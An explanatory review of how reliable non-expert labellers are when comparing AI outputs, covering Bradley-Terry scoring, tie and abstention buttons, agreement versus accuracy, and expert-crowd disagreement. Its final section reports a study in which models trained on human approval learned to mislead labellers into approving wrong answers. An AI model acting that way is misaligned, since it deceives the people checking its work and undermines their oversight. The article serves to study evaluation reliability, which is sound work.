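# Non-expert labellers' reliability in pairwise comparisons of AI outputs, including abstention

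## What labellers are asked, and what declining to choose can mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, first learn by predicting text. Prediction alone does not teach them which of many possible replies a person would want, so developers add a stage in which people judge outputs. Often the task is a pairwise comparison, in which a labeller sees two outputs for the same prompt and indicates which is better. Developers use these judgements to rank finished models and to train models towards what labellers favour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

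Labellers often judge answers that they could not have written and cannot check. Such a labeller is a non-expert on that question, whatever her other qualifications. She may pick the worse answer because it reads better. She may also decline to choose by pressing "tie" or "both bad", or by skipping the item if the interface allows it. How reliable her choices are, and whether her abstentions indicate anything about what she knows, depend a good deal on the details of the task.

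### One comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes a widely copied version of the task. Labellers see a user's prompt and several outputs on a web page with Submit and Skip buttons. They rate each output from 1 to 7, answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gives harmful advice, and then sort the outputs into ranks. The team showed labellers four to nine outputs at once to save time. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs yield 36 comparisons.

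Under the written instructions, outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless. Labellers prioritised helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

A user on warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Answer A correctly tells her in two plain sentences that she shouldn't, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that a pharmacist can suggest something else. Answer B explains in four fluent paragraphs how the two medicines act on different systems in the body, suggests taking ibuprofen at mealtimes, and wrongly concludes that the combination is safe. A pharmacist would see the error at once, but a labeller without that knowledge would see a curt refusal next to a detailed explanation, and could reasonably choose B if her instructions put helpfulness first.

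Pairs like this are realistic. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026), in the Irish Times, reports a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". People without medical training do judge such answers. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a 2023 Bloomberg investigation in which Google's contract workers, without specific expertise, assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Some projects leave such questions unrated. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public set of over 40,000 comparisons from Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had labellers flag and skip any request for medical, legal or financial advice.

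The time allowed varies a lot. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, workers on Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per response. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) carries a later Guardian report in which a rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, with about 500 words per response to read, fact-check and rate. Not all of this work was pairwise, but the constraint is the same. Fifteen minutes and a search engine might be enough to look up warfarin and ibuprofen, but three minutes probably would not be for someone who does not know where to look.

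### From verdicts to scores

A single verdict is only a choice between two texts. To get a ranking, or a signal to train on, developers need numbers, and the usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, it is 0.50. If A is ahead by 1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. If A is ahead by 2, it is 0.88.

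Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, used the formula to rank whole models. Visitors to their public website type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote, and the site then reveals the models' names. The team gave each model a score, choosing the scores whose predicted win probabilities best fit the votes.

A reward model applies the same idea to individual outputs. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs so that the difference between two outputs' scores matched the log odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. For every pair, the training penalty is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's choice. If the network scores B one point above A, the penalty is −log 0.73, about 0.31, when the labeller picks B and 1.31 when the labeller picks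 A, so picking A changes the scores much more. The language model is then trained to produce outputs that the finished reward model scores highly.

This calculation doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer the fluent wrong answer about warfarin, the best-fitting scores put it one point ahead, and adding a thousand labellers with the same weakness would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

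The basic Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a labeller who names no winner, although extensions give ties their own probability. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped them from reward-model training. Dropping ties can hide the fact that most labellers were unsure. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers cannot tell whether A or B is right and mark a tie, while 29 choose B and 11 choose A. Without the ties, B wins 29 of 40 comparisons, or 72.5 per cent, and its score ends up about one point higher than A's. B would have almost the same lead if 73 of the 100 had preferred it and the other 27 had preferred A.

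### Who the labellers are

Crowd workers take short paid tasks through online marketplaces. MultiPref is a public set of 10,461 comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that it had 189 labellers, all from the marketplace Prolific, while *ResponseRank* (2025) gives 227. Each pair got two verdicts from ordinary crowd workers and two from "experts", here meaning people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain.

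General contractors stay longer and receive training. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 through Upwork and Scale AI. Workforces have since grown. The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers across seven to ten firms.

Arena users are volunteers who vote on answers to their own questions. Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024. A user who asks about warfarin and ibuprofen because she wants to know the answer is almost certainly not an expert on that question. Other users ask questions they can already answer, to test the models.

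Some labellers are domain specialists. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and software engineering experience for code. OpenAI had more than 260 practising physicians from 60 countries assess over 600,000 outputs of its health product across two years, according to iXBT's *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), a Russian news report.

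Whether a project hires experts or crowd workers affects the data. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that MultiPref's expert and crowd groups sometimes named opposite winners for the same pair. But a job title does not make someone an expert on every item she labels. A cardiologist can check answers about warfarin but may be unable to judge answers about tenancy law. Expertise can fall short even on nearby topics. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had experts look again at the questions where their scores differed most from a model's, and let them keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They switched more often when the topic was near their field than when it was inside it. With ten questions per setting, this is only suggestive, and some of the switching may have been justified, since the model's reasoning could clarify details they had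 missed. The result does fit a definition of "non-expert" that depends on both the person and the question.

### Four reasons for not naming a winner

Sometimes a labeller names no winner because the outputs are equal. If both answers advise against ibuprofen in nearly the same words, a labeller who chooses "tie" has judged them correctly.

Sometimes a labeller declines to choose because the two answers are good in ways she cannot compare. Suppose two answers about a painkiller are both correct. One gives only the size of the bleeding risk, while the other is vague about the risk but lists the warning signs and names a safer painkiller. She can understand both completely and still have no common scale for judging them. This differs from finding them equally good. One way to tell is to improve one answer slightly and see whether she now chooses it, as she should if she had thought them equal.

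A labeller may also decline because she doesn't know which answer is right, as when she cannot tell whether A or B in the warfarin example is true. This is abstention in the strict sense, and it reflects her lack of knowledge, since the two answers are far from equal. If she can only decline by pressing a button marked "tie", her vote wrongly records the answers as equal, even though she is honestly reporting that she can't tell.

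A labeller may also choose the middle option because she is not trying. With a timer running, it is a quick answer that looks respectable. Survey researchers use the word "satisficing" for giving the first acceptable answer to save effort. A labeller who is not trying may just as easily press A, though, so low effort can also lead labellers to pick a winner.

The response options determine how much anyone can learn about why a labeller declined to choose. Chiang and colleagues offer "tie" and "both are bad" explicitly for users "who are unsure", so either vote can mean that the user judged the outputs equal or couldn't tell which was better. "Both are bad" adds that the outputs fall below some standard, but two bad answers can still differ in quality. In the final evaluations for InstructGPT, labellers choosing between two similarly helpful outputs with different faults had to ask which was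 more likely to harm someone, and mark a tie if that was unclear. The skip option didn't record this uncertainty separately either, because the team meant it for prompts whose intent was very unclear.

The scale in Wang and colleagues' dataset has six steps and no midpoint, plus an option for "neither response is valid". An undecided labeller therefore has to favour one response. The dataset still contains ties because it averages and rounds the labellers' scores. If two labellers find the second response slightly better and one finds the first slightly better, the average rounds to zero and the dataset records the pair as equal, although no labeller rated it that way.

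Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, asked more than 1,900 native speakers to compare synthetic speech in ten Indian languages, using four buttons: Model A, Model B, Both Good and Both Bad. There was no "Cannot tell" button, which probably matters less here because native speakers can hear whether a voice sounds natural. If the warfarin answers were compared with the same buttons, a labeller who could not judge them could avoid picking one only by rating both good or both bad.

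Until December 2024, Google's guidelines told contractors to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise to rate it. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who is shown a niche cardiology question. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the rule then became "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they did not. One contractor objected that they thought skipping was meant to pass the item to someone better. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. The note still records what the rater did not understand, but whoever uses the rating has to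 read it too.

| Buttons | Where | What happens to the four reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First or second only | Forced-choice tasks | All four become guesses and look like preferences |
| Six steps without a midpoint, plus "neither response is valid" | Wang and colleagues | All four become a lean to one side, unless the labeller rejects an output pair outright |
| Five steps with a tie in the middle | MultiPref | All four can meet at the midpoint |
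| First, second, "tie", "both are bad" | Chiang and colleagues | All four can end up under "tie" or "both are bad" |
| First, second, "both good", "both bad" | Anand and colleagues | All four merge, and each also becomes a claim about quality |
| Ranks with ties, plus Skip | Ouyang and colleagues | All four can end up as a tie; Skip is for unclear prompts |
| Rating, plus a skip for lack of expertise | Google's contractors until December 2024 | Not knowing has its own exit, which a labeller who is not trying can also use |

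### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often two labellers, or one labeller on two occasions, give the same verdict. Accuracy is how often a verdict matches an independently established right answer. Researchers usually report agreement for preference datasets because most items have no established right answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time.

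Some agreement is luck. Two people tossing coins between A and B would agree on half the items. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that takes this out by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the agreement that was available beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

With observed agreement of 73 per cent and expected chance agreement of 50 per cent, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

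Chance agreement depends on how often labellers choose each response. If they use three responses equally often, it falls to a third, and the same 73 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.60. If one response dominates, chance agreement rises. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives an example using four AI judges instead of people and Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's that works for more than two raters. The judges agreed 84.3 per cent of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, but chance would have produced 74.7 per cent agreement, so kappa was only 0.379.

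Data cleaning also affects measured agreement. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three verdicts per item that agreed best and discarding items where even those three were far apart, and they attribute part of the result to this filtering. The figure gives little indication of how often two labellers would agree on a new pair.

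Kappa corrects for chance agreement but doesn't measure whether labellers are right. Suppose each labeller is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the better answer appears first half the time. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 0.73 is consistent with either p = 0.84 or p = 0.16, so labellers who are right 84 per cent of the time have the same kappa, 0.46, as those who are wrong 84 per cent of the time. On most questions it is sensible to assume that labellers are usually right. That assumption is less safe on questions like the one about warfarin, where fluency sways everyone towards the same answer. A group that chose the fluent wrong answer every time would have a kappa of 1.

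## How far non-experts agree with experts, with each other and with themselves

Most published figures on the reliability of preference data are agreement rates. The best-known ones date from 2019 to 2024, when labellers compared the outputs of much weaker models, so they are now mostly of historical interest. Depending on the study, an "expert" can be someone with a relevant degree, a graduate student using a search engine, or the researcher who wrote the labelling instructions.

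### The early figures

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports some of the lowest agreement rates. The researchers picked the same output as labellers hired through Scale AI 38 per cent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 per cent of the time on summaries. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that they were choosing among four outputs, so guessing would have given 25 per cent. The researchers agreed with each other only about 60 per cent of the time.

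*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a later OpenAI summarisation project in which people compared pairs of summaries, so guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons (plus or minus 2 points), researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent (plus or minus 4), and labellers agreed with each other on 72 per cent. These figures don't show that the labellers judged better than the researchers, because the margins of error overlap and OpenAI had kept only labellers who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with its own staff. During training, it also told labellers which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

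Agreement also depended on how difficult the comparison was. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80 per cent when one came from a weak model and the other from a person. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time. This rise may be partly due to people noticing what they had missed and partly due to people giving way to a confident colleague.

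The InstructGPT labellers had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without the test, and its members agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, so the screening probably doesn't explain the agreement. Anthropic chose its crowd workers mainly for how well they wrote and conversed with the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that their average agreement with Anthropic's researchers was about 63 per cent, which it calls poor. It adds that the workforce changed during the project and probably improved.

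How a study counts ties can change its agreement rate more than any of the factors above. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. On the first turn of each conversation, they agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time with ties included and 81 per cent when the team counted only votes for a winner. Excluding ties also raises chance agreement from a third to a half, but kappa, which corrects for this, still rises from about 0.45 to 0.62. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives half a point when exactly one of two labellers calls a tie, so its rate of 0.72 is not comparable with either MT-Bench figure.

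The early study that comes closest to testing non-experts against experts is Chiang and colleagues' check on Chatbot Arena. Berkeley graduate students re-judged 160 randomly chosen battles without knowing which model had written each answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Arena users agreed with them 72.8 to 83.1 per cent of the time, depending on the student and the pair of models. The students agreed with each other 89.8 per cent of the time on one pair of models and 79.4 per cent on the other. On the second pair, one student agreed with Arena users more often than with the other student.

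Chiang and colleagues attribute the students' disagreements mostly to prompts with no right answer, and most of the remaining gap of 5 to 10 points to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is plausible, but the students may have caught more errors because they looked things up, which a patient non-expert could also have done.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same items

Jha's August 2026 reanalysis of MultiPref compares crowd workers with experts more directly, because both groups judged every item in that dataset. It is a single-author preprint, and Jha plans to release the code only after a venue accepts the paper.

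Only two people from each group judged each pair, so a group has no majority unless both agree. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of items, and an analyst needs a rule to decide what a split group preferred. Depending on that rule, the crowd and the experts prefer opposite outputs on 2.5 to 29.8 per cent of items.

Jha's main result uses only the 2,885 items, 27.6 per cent of the dataset, on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowd workers' verdict still differed from the experts' on 23.6 per cent of these items. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and on the other 14.4 per cent one group called a tie while the other chose a winner.

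Jha regards 9.2 per cent as a lower bound, since unanimous items are probably easier. The 2.5 per cent figure is consistent with this because it counts the same reversals, about 265, as a share of all 10,461 pairs rather than of the 2,885 unanimous items. The rule behind it records every split as a tie, so two groups can pick opposite winners only when both are unanimous.

The reversals can't be assumed to be crowd workers' mistakes, because Jha had no right answers to check them against. A second comparison in the same preprint also suggests that crowd workers weren't the cause, since disagreement was about as large without them. On 246 MT-Bench items, the benchmark's own authors and the experts they recruited gave different verdicts 30.5 per cent of the time and named opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time.

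Jha doesn't report how often two crowd workers agreed, but the published numbers give a partial figure. The experts were unanimous on 49.9 per cent of items, and both groups were unanimous on 27.6 per cent, so the crowd workers agreed on 55 per cent of the items where the experts agreed. Their rate across all items is probably lower, because pairs that divide experts are likely to divide other people too. In this dataset, the experts seem to have been about as divided among themselves as the crowd workers were.

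| Work | Labeller with labeller | Labeller with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, choosing one of four | not given | 38% and 46% | about 60% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 72% | 77% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% and 77.3% | not given | not given |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | not given | about 63% | not given |
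| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, first turn | not given | not given | 63% with ties, 81% without |
| Chiang and colleagues | not given | 72.8% to 83.1% | 79.4% and 89.8% |
| Jha, MultiPref | 55% where the experts agree | 76.4% where both groups are unanimous | 49.9% |

The rows are hard to compare, and even the cells within the last row cover different items. Agreement between the crowd and experts (76.4 per cent) is far higher than agreement among experts (49.9 per cent) only because the first figure leaves out every item that split either group.

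Jha found that the groups ranked the six models in the same order in both datasets, although they differed on many single items. Averaging thousands of verdicts into a win rate largely cancels out reversals in opposite directions.

Jha then worked out how much luck this involved. Switching from one group to the other typically shifted a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation) and the gap between two models by 2.6 points. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart. If shifts follow a normal distribution, that gap had a 38 per cent chance of reversing, although it did not. When Jha redrew the items at random and ranked the models again, at least one model changed place in 28 per cent of the draws.

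With more models in the same range, the gaps shrink. Ten evenly spaced models would be about 2.2 points apart, which gives each neighbouring pair roughly a 20 per cent chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps is then about 1 − 0.80⁹, or 0.87. Jha gives 0.86 for ten models and 0.9997 for twenty. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent across models, which is hard to test with only six models. But models on public leaderboards are usually closer together than this, so the risk there is probably higher.

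Reward models benefit less from cancellation because they learn from individual pairs. Developers who validate an AI judge by how often it agrees with people also benefit less. Jha tested three such judges, and all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so a developer could make the same judge look better by hiring crowd workers or worse by hiring experts.

### Why labellers disagree

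*Beyond Consensus* (2026) divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, of which the task is the easiest to change. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference, which left each worker to decide how much weight to give safety. When they were asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. *RMB* (2024) also separates the two, and its student labellers agreed on 70 per cent of helpfulness comparisons and 86 per cent of harmlessness comparisons.

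Clearer criteria help too. In *BeaverTails* (2023), the researchers and labellers first disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful and how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control. Revising the criteria raised agreement in quality checks by about 15 per cent, and over two months the rate rose from 60–70 per cent to around 90 per cent. The labellers had learned to apply the researchers' definition of harm, but they may not have become any better at spotting false claims.

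*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed account of disagreements that remain once the task is set. The researchers looked for pairs on which labellers preferred different outputs, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39 per cent of MultiPref and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the apparent causes of each disagreement, often more than one.

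Length was the most common factor in disagreements, at 38 per cent of the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Layout was a factor in 20 and 32 per cent, and ambiguous prompts in 20 and 22 per cent. For example, when a prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one output described the server and the other acted as one, and both were reasonable readings. Errors in the outputs were a factor in only 14 and 24 per cent. The paper concludes that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that treating it as noise is a mistake. Standard reward models do treat it as noise, and in the paper's tests they favoured one output about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where labellers agreed.

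That conclusion may give too little weight to error. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts, without asking the labellers. Three of the researchers classified some of the same pairs independently, and their kappa was just under 0.6, which is respectable but leaves room for doubt. The researchers could also miss errors themselves. For example, one who didn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together would probably attribute a disagreement over a short answer and a long one to length. The sample also includes only pairs on which labellers disagreed, so it leaves out any mistake that every labeller made.

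*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) offers some evidence that non-experts lack knowledge, although its crowd workers rated single responses rather than comparing pairs. Agreement between each worker's scores and the average of the other workers' scores had an alpha of 0.320, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the workers' average. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3 and suggested that the workers lacked domain knowledge or time. Their reading is not neutral, because they were defending their own use of o3 as a judge.

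Labellers with more education and more time still disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems. They first had to match the researchers' verdicts on 80 per cent of practice pairs. Under the guidelines, they had to read both reports in full, were advised to spend 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and could pass a topic outside their expertise to someone else. They could not declare a tie. Across 5,651 pairs with three verdicts each, two experts agreed 71.4 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.428), and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs.

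Part of the reason is that the team kept only the two best reports for each question, so the pairs were close in quality. Agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 on law and regulation, 0.476 on science and technology, 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. We would expect this order if people agree more where they can check claims.

Lv and colleagues make a common mistake in treating 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these verdicts. Such a model predicts the majority verdict, and individual experts match the majority more often than they match each other. All three match it on the 57.8 per cent of pairs where they are unanimous, and two of the three match it on the rest, so an expert matches it on average in 0.578 + 0.422 × 2/3, or about 86 per cent, of pairs. That figure is slightly too high, because each expert's own vote helps to form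 the majority, but it shows that a model could exceed 71.4 per cent.

### The same labeller twice

If labellers disagree mostly because their tastes differ, each labeller should at least agree with herself. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that this holds often enough. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, they argue that developers should ask whether people's verdicts express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. Some verdicts may be non-attitudes, survey researchers' term for answers from people who hold no opinion on the matter.

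Their evidence comes from two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. People scored chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The team used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. People were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

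The paper also reports that the median PRISM labeller was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of her pairs, and concludes that inconsistency is routine for the typical person. But the overall rate was 19.9 per cent, so the more consistent people probably supplied most of the pairs. Many of the inconsistent people may therefore have had only one or two pairs each, too few to judge them on.

The PluriHarms total also needs care because it comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other, so different scores were appropriate. The other three pairs differed only in wording, which makes them a better test of consistency. On these, labellers' two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's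 controls, and 0 to a rephrased version of the same request.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to explain the inconsistencies in the 44 PRISM cases where someone had scored an identical prompt and reply at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes. In one of these, a labeller scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person scored an even-handed reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, and may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

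These proportions are weak evidence. They come from only 44 cases, which the team selected because they were inconsistent, so the 25 are 57 per cent of the contradictions, not of all the scores. The classification also depended partly on content. The team treated a contradiction about a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting offers little to have a preference about, so it is unsurprising that every contradiction on generic content was classified as a non-attitude.

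In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's classification of a prompt as harmful or not for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency.

How people use the scale may explain some of this. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent even if they read carelessly, because their scores barely vary. Removing inconsistent people would then favour those who use the top of the scale. There is also no independent standard for judging whether the old or the new classifications were correct. Still, the choice of whom to keep can change the safety label on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

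These results all concern scores, and pairwise comparisons might be more consistent. Someone who gives a reply 60 on Monday and 80 on Friday may be using the scale differently, and could still prefer that reply to the same alternative on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. Neither dataset can be used to test this, because neither includes repeat judgements of the same pair by the same person.

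OpenAI's summarisation project provides indirect evidence on whether labellers' pairwise judgements stay consistent over time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that most batches included comparisons between a model's summaries and human-written ones, and that the share of verdicts for each side stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the group's preferences were stable, but individual labellers could have changed their minds in opposite directions without changing the overall share.

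Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the labellers' inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. However, people can pass an attention check without reading every item carefully, and one would expect attention to lapse on a greeting. The researchers also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

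Two other objections are statistical. The first is that inconsistencies average out across many labellers. The authors reply that the inconsistencies tilt towards leniency and so wouldn't cancel out, but this reply is only as strong as the evidence for the tilt. The second is that better noise models, with separate settings for each labeller and item, could account for any pattern. The authors accept that such models exist, but say that a non-attitude, which contains no information about values, needs different handling from a judgement that is informative under one wording and not another. That seems right in principle, but it requires telling the two apart, and sorting 44 cases by hand doesn't yet show how to do that at scale.

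The paper argues that a developer could limit the cost of repeated questions by repeating only a small subset. It also argues that safety training and evaluation still depend on human judgement, though human feedback may matter less overall as developers train on tasks with checkable answers.

The paper leaves open how common the problem is, whether it harms finished models, and whether removing inconsistent labellers would improve a reward model. In 2020, OpenAI found that leaving out labellers who agreed less with its researchers did not make its reward models more accurate, and that including low-confidence verdicts was still better than omitting them.

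### From agreement to accuracy

Studies in this literature repeatedly report agreement of around 73 per cent. A simple model assumes that labellers make errors independently and that each is right with probability p, so two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under this model, 73 per cent agreement implies an accuracy of 0.84, provided that labellers do better than chance.

An accuracy of 84 per cent is close to a best case, because it assumes that every item is equally hard. If labellers were always right on 46 per cent of items and guessed at random on the other 54 per cent, they would agree on all of the first group and half of the second. That is still 73 per cent agreement, but they would be right only 73 per cent of the time. For equally skilled labellers who are never worse than chance on any item, 73 per cent agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 73 to 84 per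 cent.

OpenAI's summarisation data allow a rough check on whether errors were independent. Labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time, which implies an accuracy p of 0.83 under the simple model. They also agreed with researchers 72 per cent of the time on the relevant items, which implies the same accuracy for the researchers. If errors were independent, a majority of three such labellers would be right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.92. It would then match a researcher 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 of the time, or about 78 per cent, which is close to the observed 77 per cent.

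The labellers' errors therefore look largely independent of one another, but only if an error is defined as a disagreement with the researchers. If labellers and researchers all tended to prefer a fluent summary that misstated the original post, the calculation would count that preference as correct.

Shared errors of this kind can greatly lower accuracy without changing how often labellers agree. Some items are traps, meaning that the worse output is the more attractive one, as with the warfarin answers. If labellers choose the better output 84 per cent of the time on ordinary items and only 16 per cent on traps, two labellers will agree 73 per cent of the time on either kind, so overall agreement stays at 73 per cent however many traps there are.

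| Share of items that are traps | Agreement between two labellers | Accuracy of one labeller | Accuracy of a majority of three | Accuracy of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| 10% | 73% | 77% | 85% | 90% |
| 25% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding labellers makes the majority vote more accurate on ordinary items but less accurate on traps, where most labellers choose the worse answer. If a quarter of the items are traps, even thousands of labellers per item would reach only 75 per cent accuracy. A developer cannot tell from the agreement column which row describes its own data. To find out, it needs items for which someone has established the better answer by other means.

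## How often non-experts are right when the better answer is known

Researchers measure accuracy using questions with known right answers. To establish those answers, they may run a program against a set of tests, ask specialists, or give careful readers unlimited time with a text. They then hide the answers from non-experts, have them judge AI outputs, and count how often their verdicts are right. This method would work for the warfarin question, which a pharmacist can settle, but it doesn't cover questions without a right answer, such as which of two poems is more moving.

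Most of them show one output at a time instead of a pair. A simple model relates the two formats. Suppose a labeller approves a correct output with probability h and a wrong one with probability f, and judges each output on its own. When she sees one of each, she picks the one she approves of, and guesses if she approves of both or neither. Her chance of picking the correct output is

h(1 − f) + ½[hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)] = ½ + (h − f)/2

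A labeller who approves 90 per cent of correct outputs and 40 per cent of wrong ones will be right on 75 per cent of pairs. A labeller who approves nearly everything will do little better than chance.

Accuracy on real pairs can be higher or lower than this model predicts. When two answers contradict each other, the labeller knows that at least one is wrong and can weigh how convincing each is. But a pair also makes differences in length and tone easier to see, and these may lead her to choose the worse answer. Results from single outputs are therefore a rough guide to pairwise accuracy.

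### Before and after training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested labellers on outputs from two small open models. The models are now long out of date, and so are the exact figures. For a reading task, they recruited 35 people through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each item had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. Labellers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For a programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

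The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Labellers judged the model's outputs from before and after the researchers trained it on a stand-in for human approval. The labellers did not know which outputs were which, and no labeller saw the same question twice.

Labellers rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The researchers counted anything above 50 as approval and 50 or below as rejection. An undecided labeller who chose 50 therefore never counted as approving a wrong output.

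| Task, and what the model trained on | Labellers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Best accuracy on pairs in the simple model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; a reward model built from judgements on the same task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 80%, 67% |
| Reading; a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 77%, 65% |
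| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 85%, 76% |

The last column is calculated with the formula above, assuming that labellers approve every correct output. That assumption is generous, so their real accuracy on pairs is probably lower.

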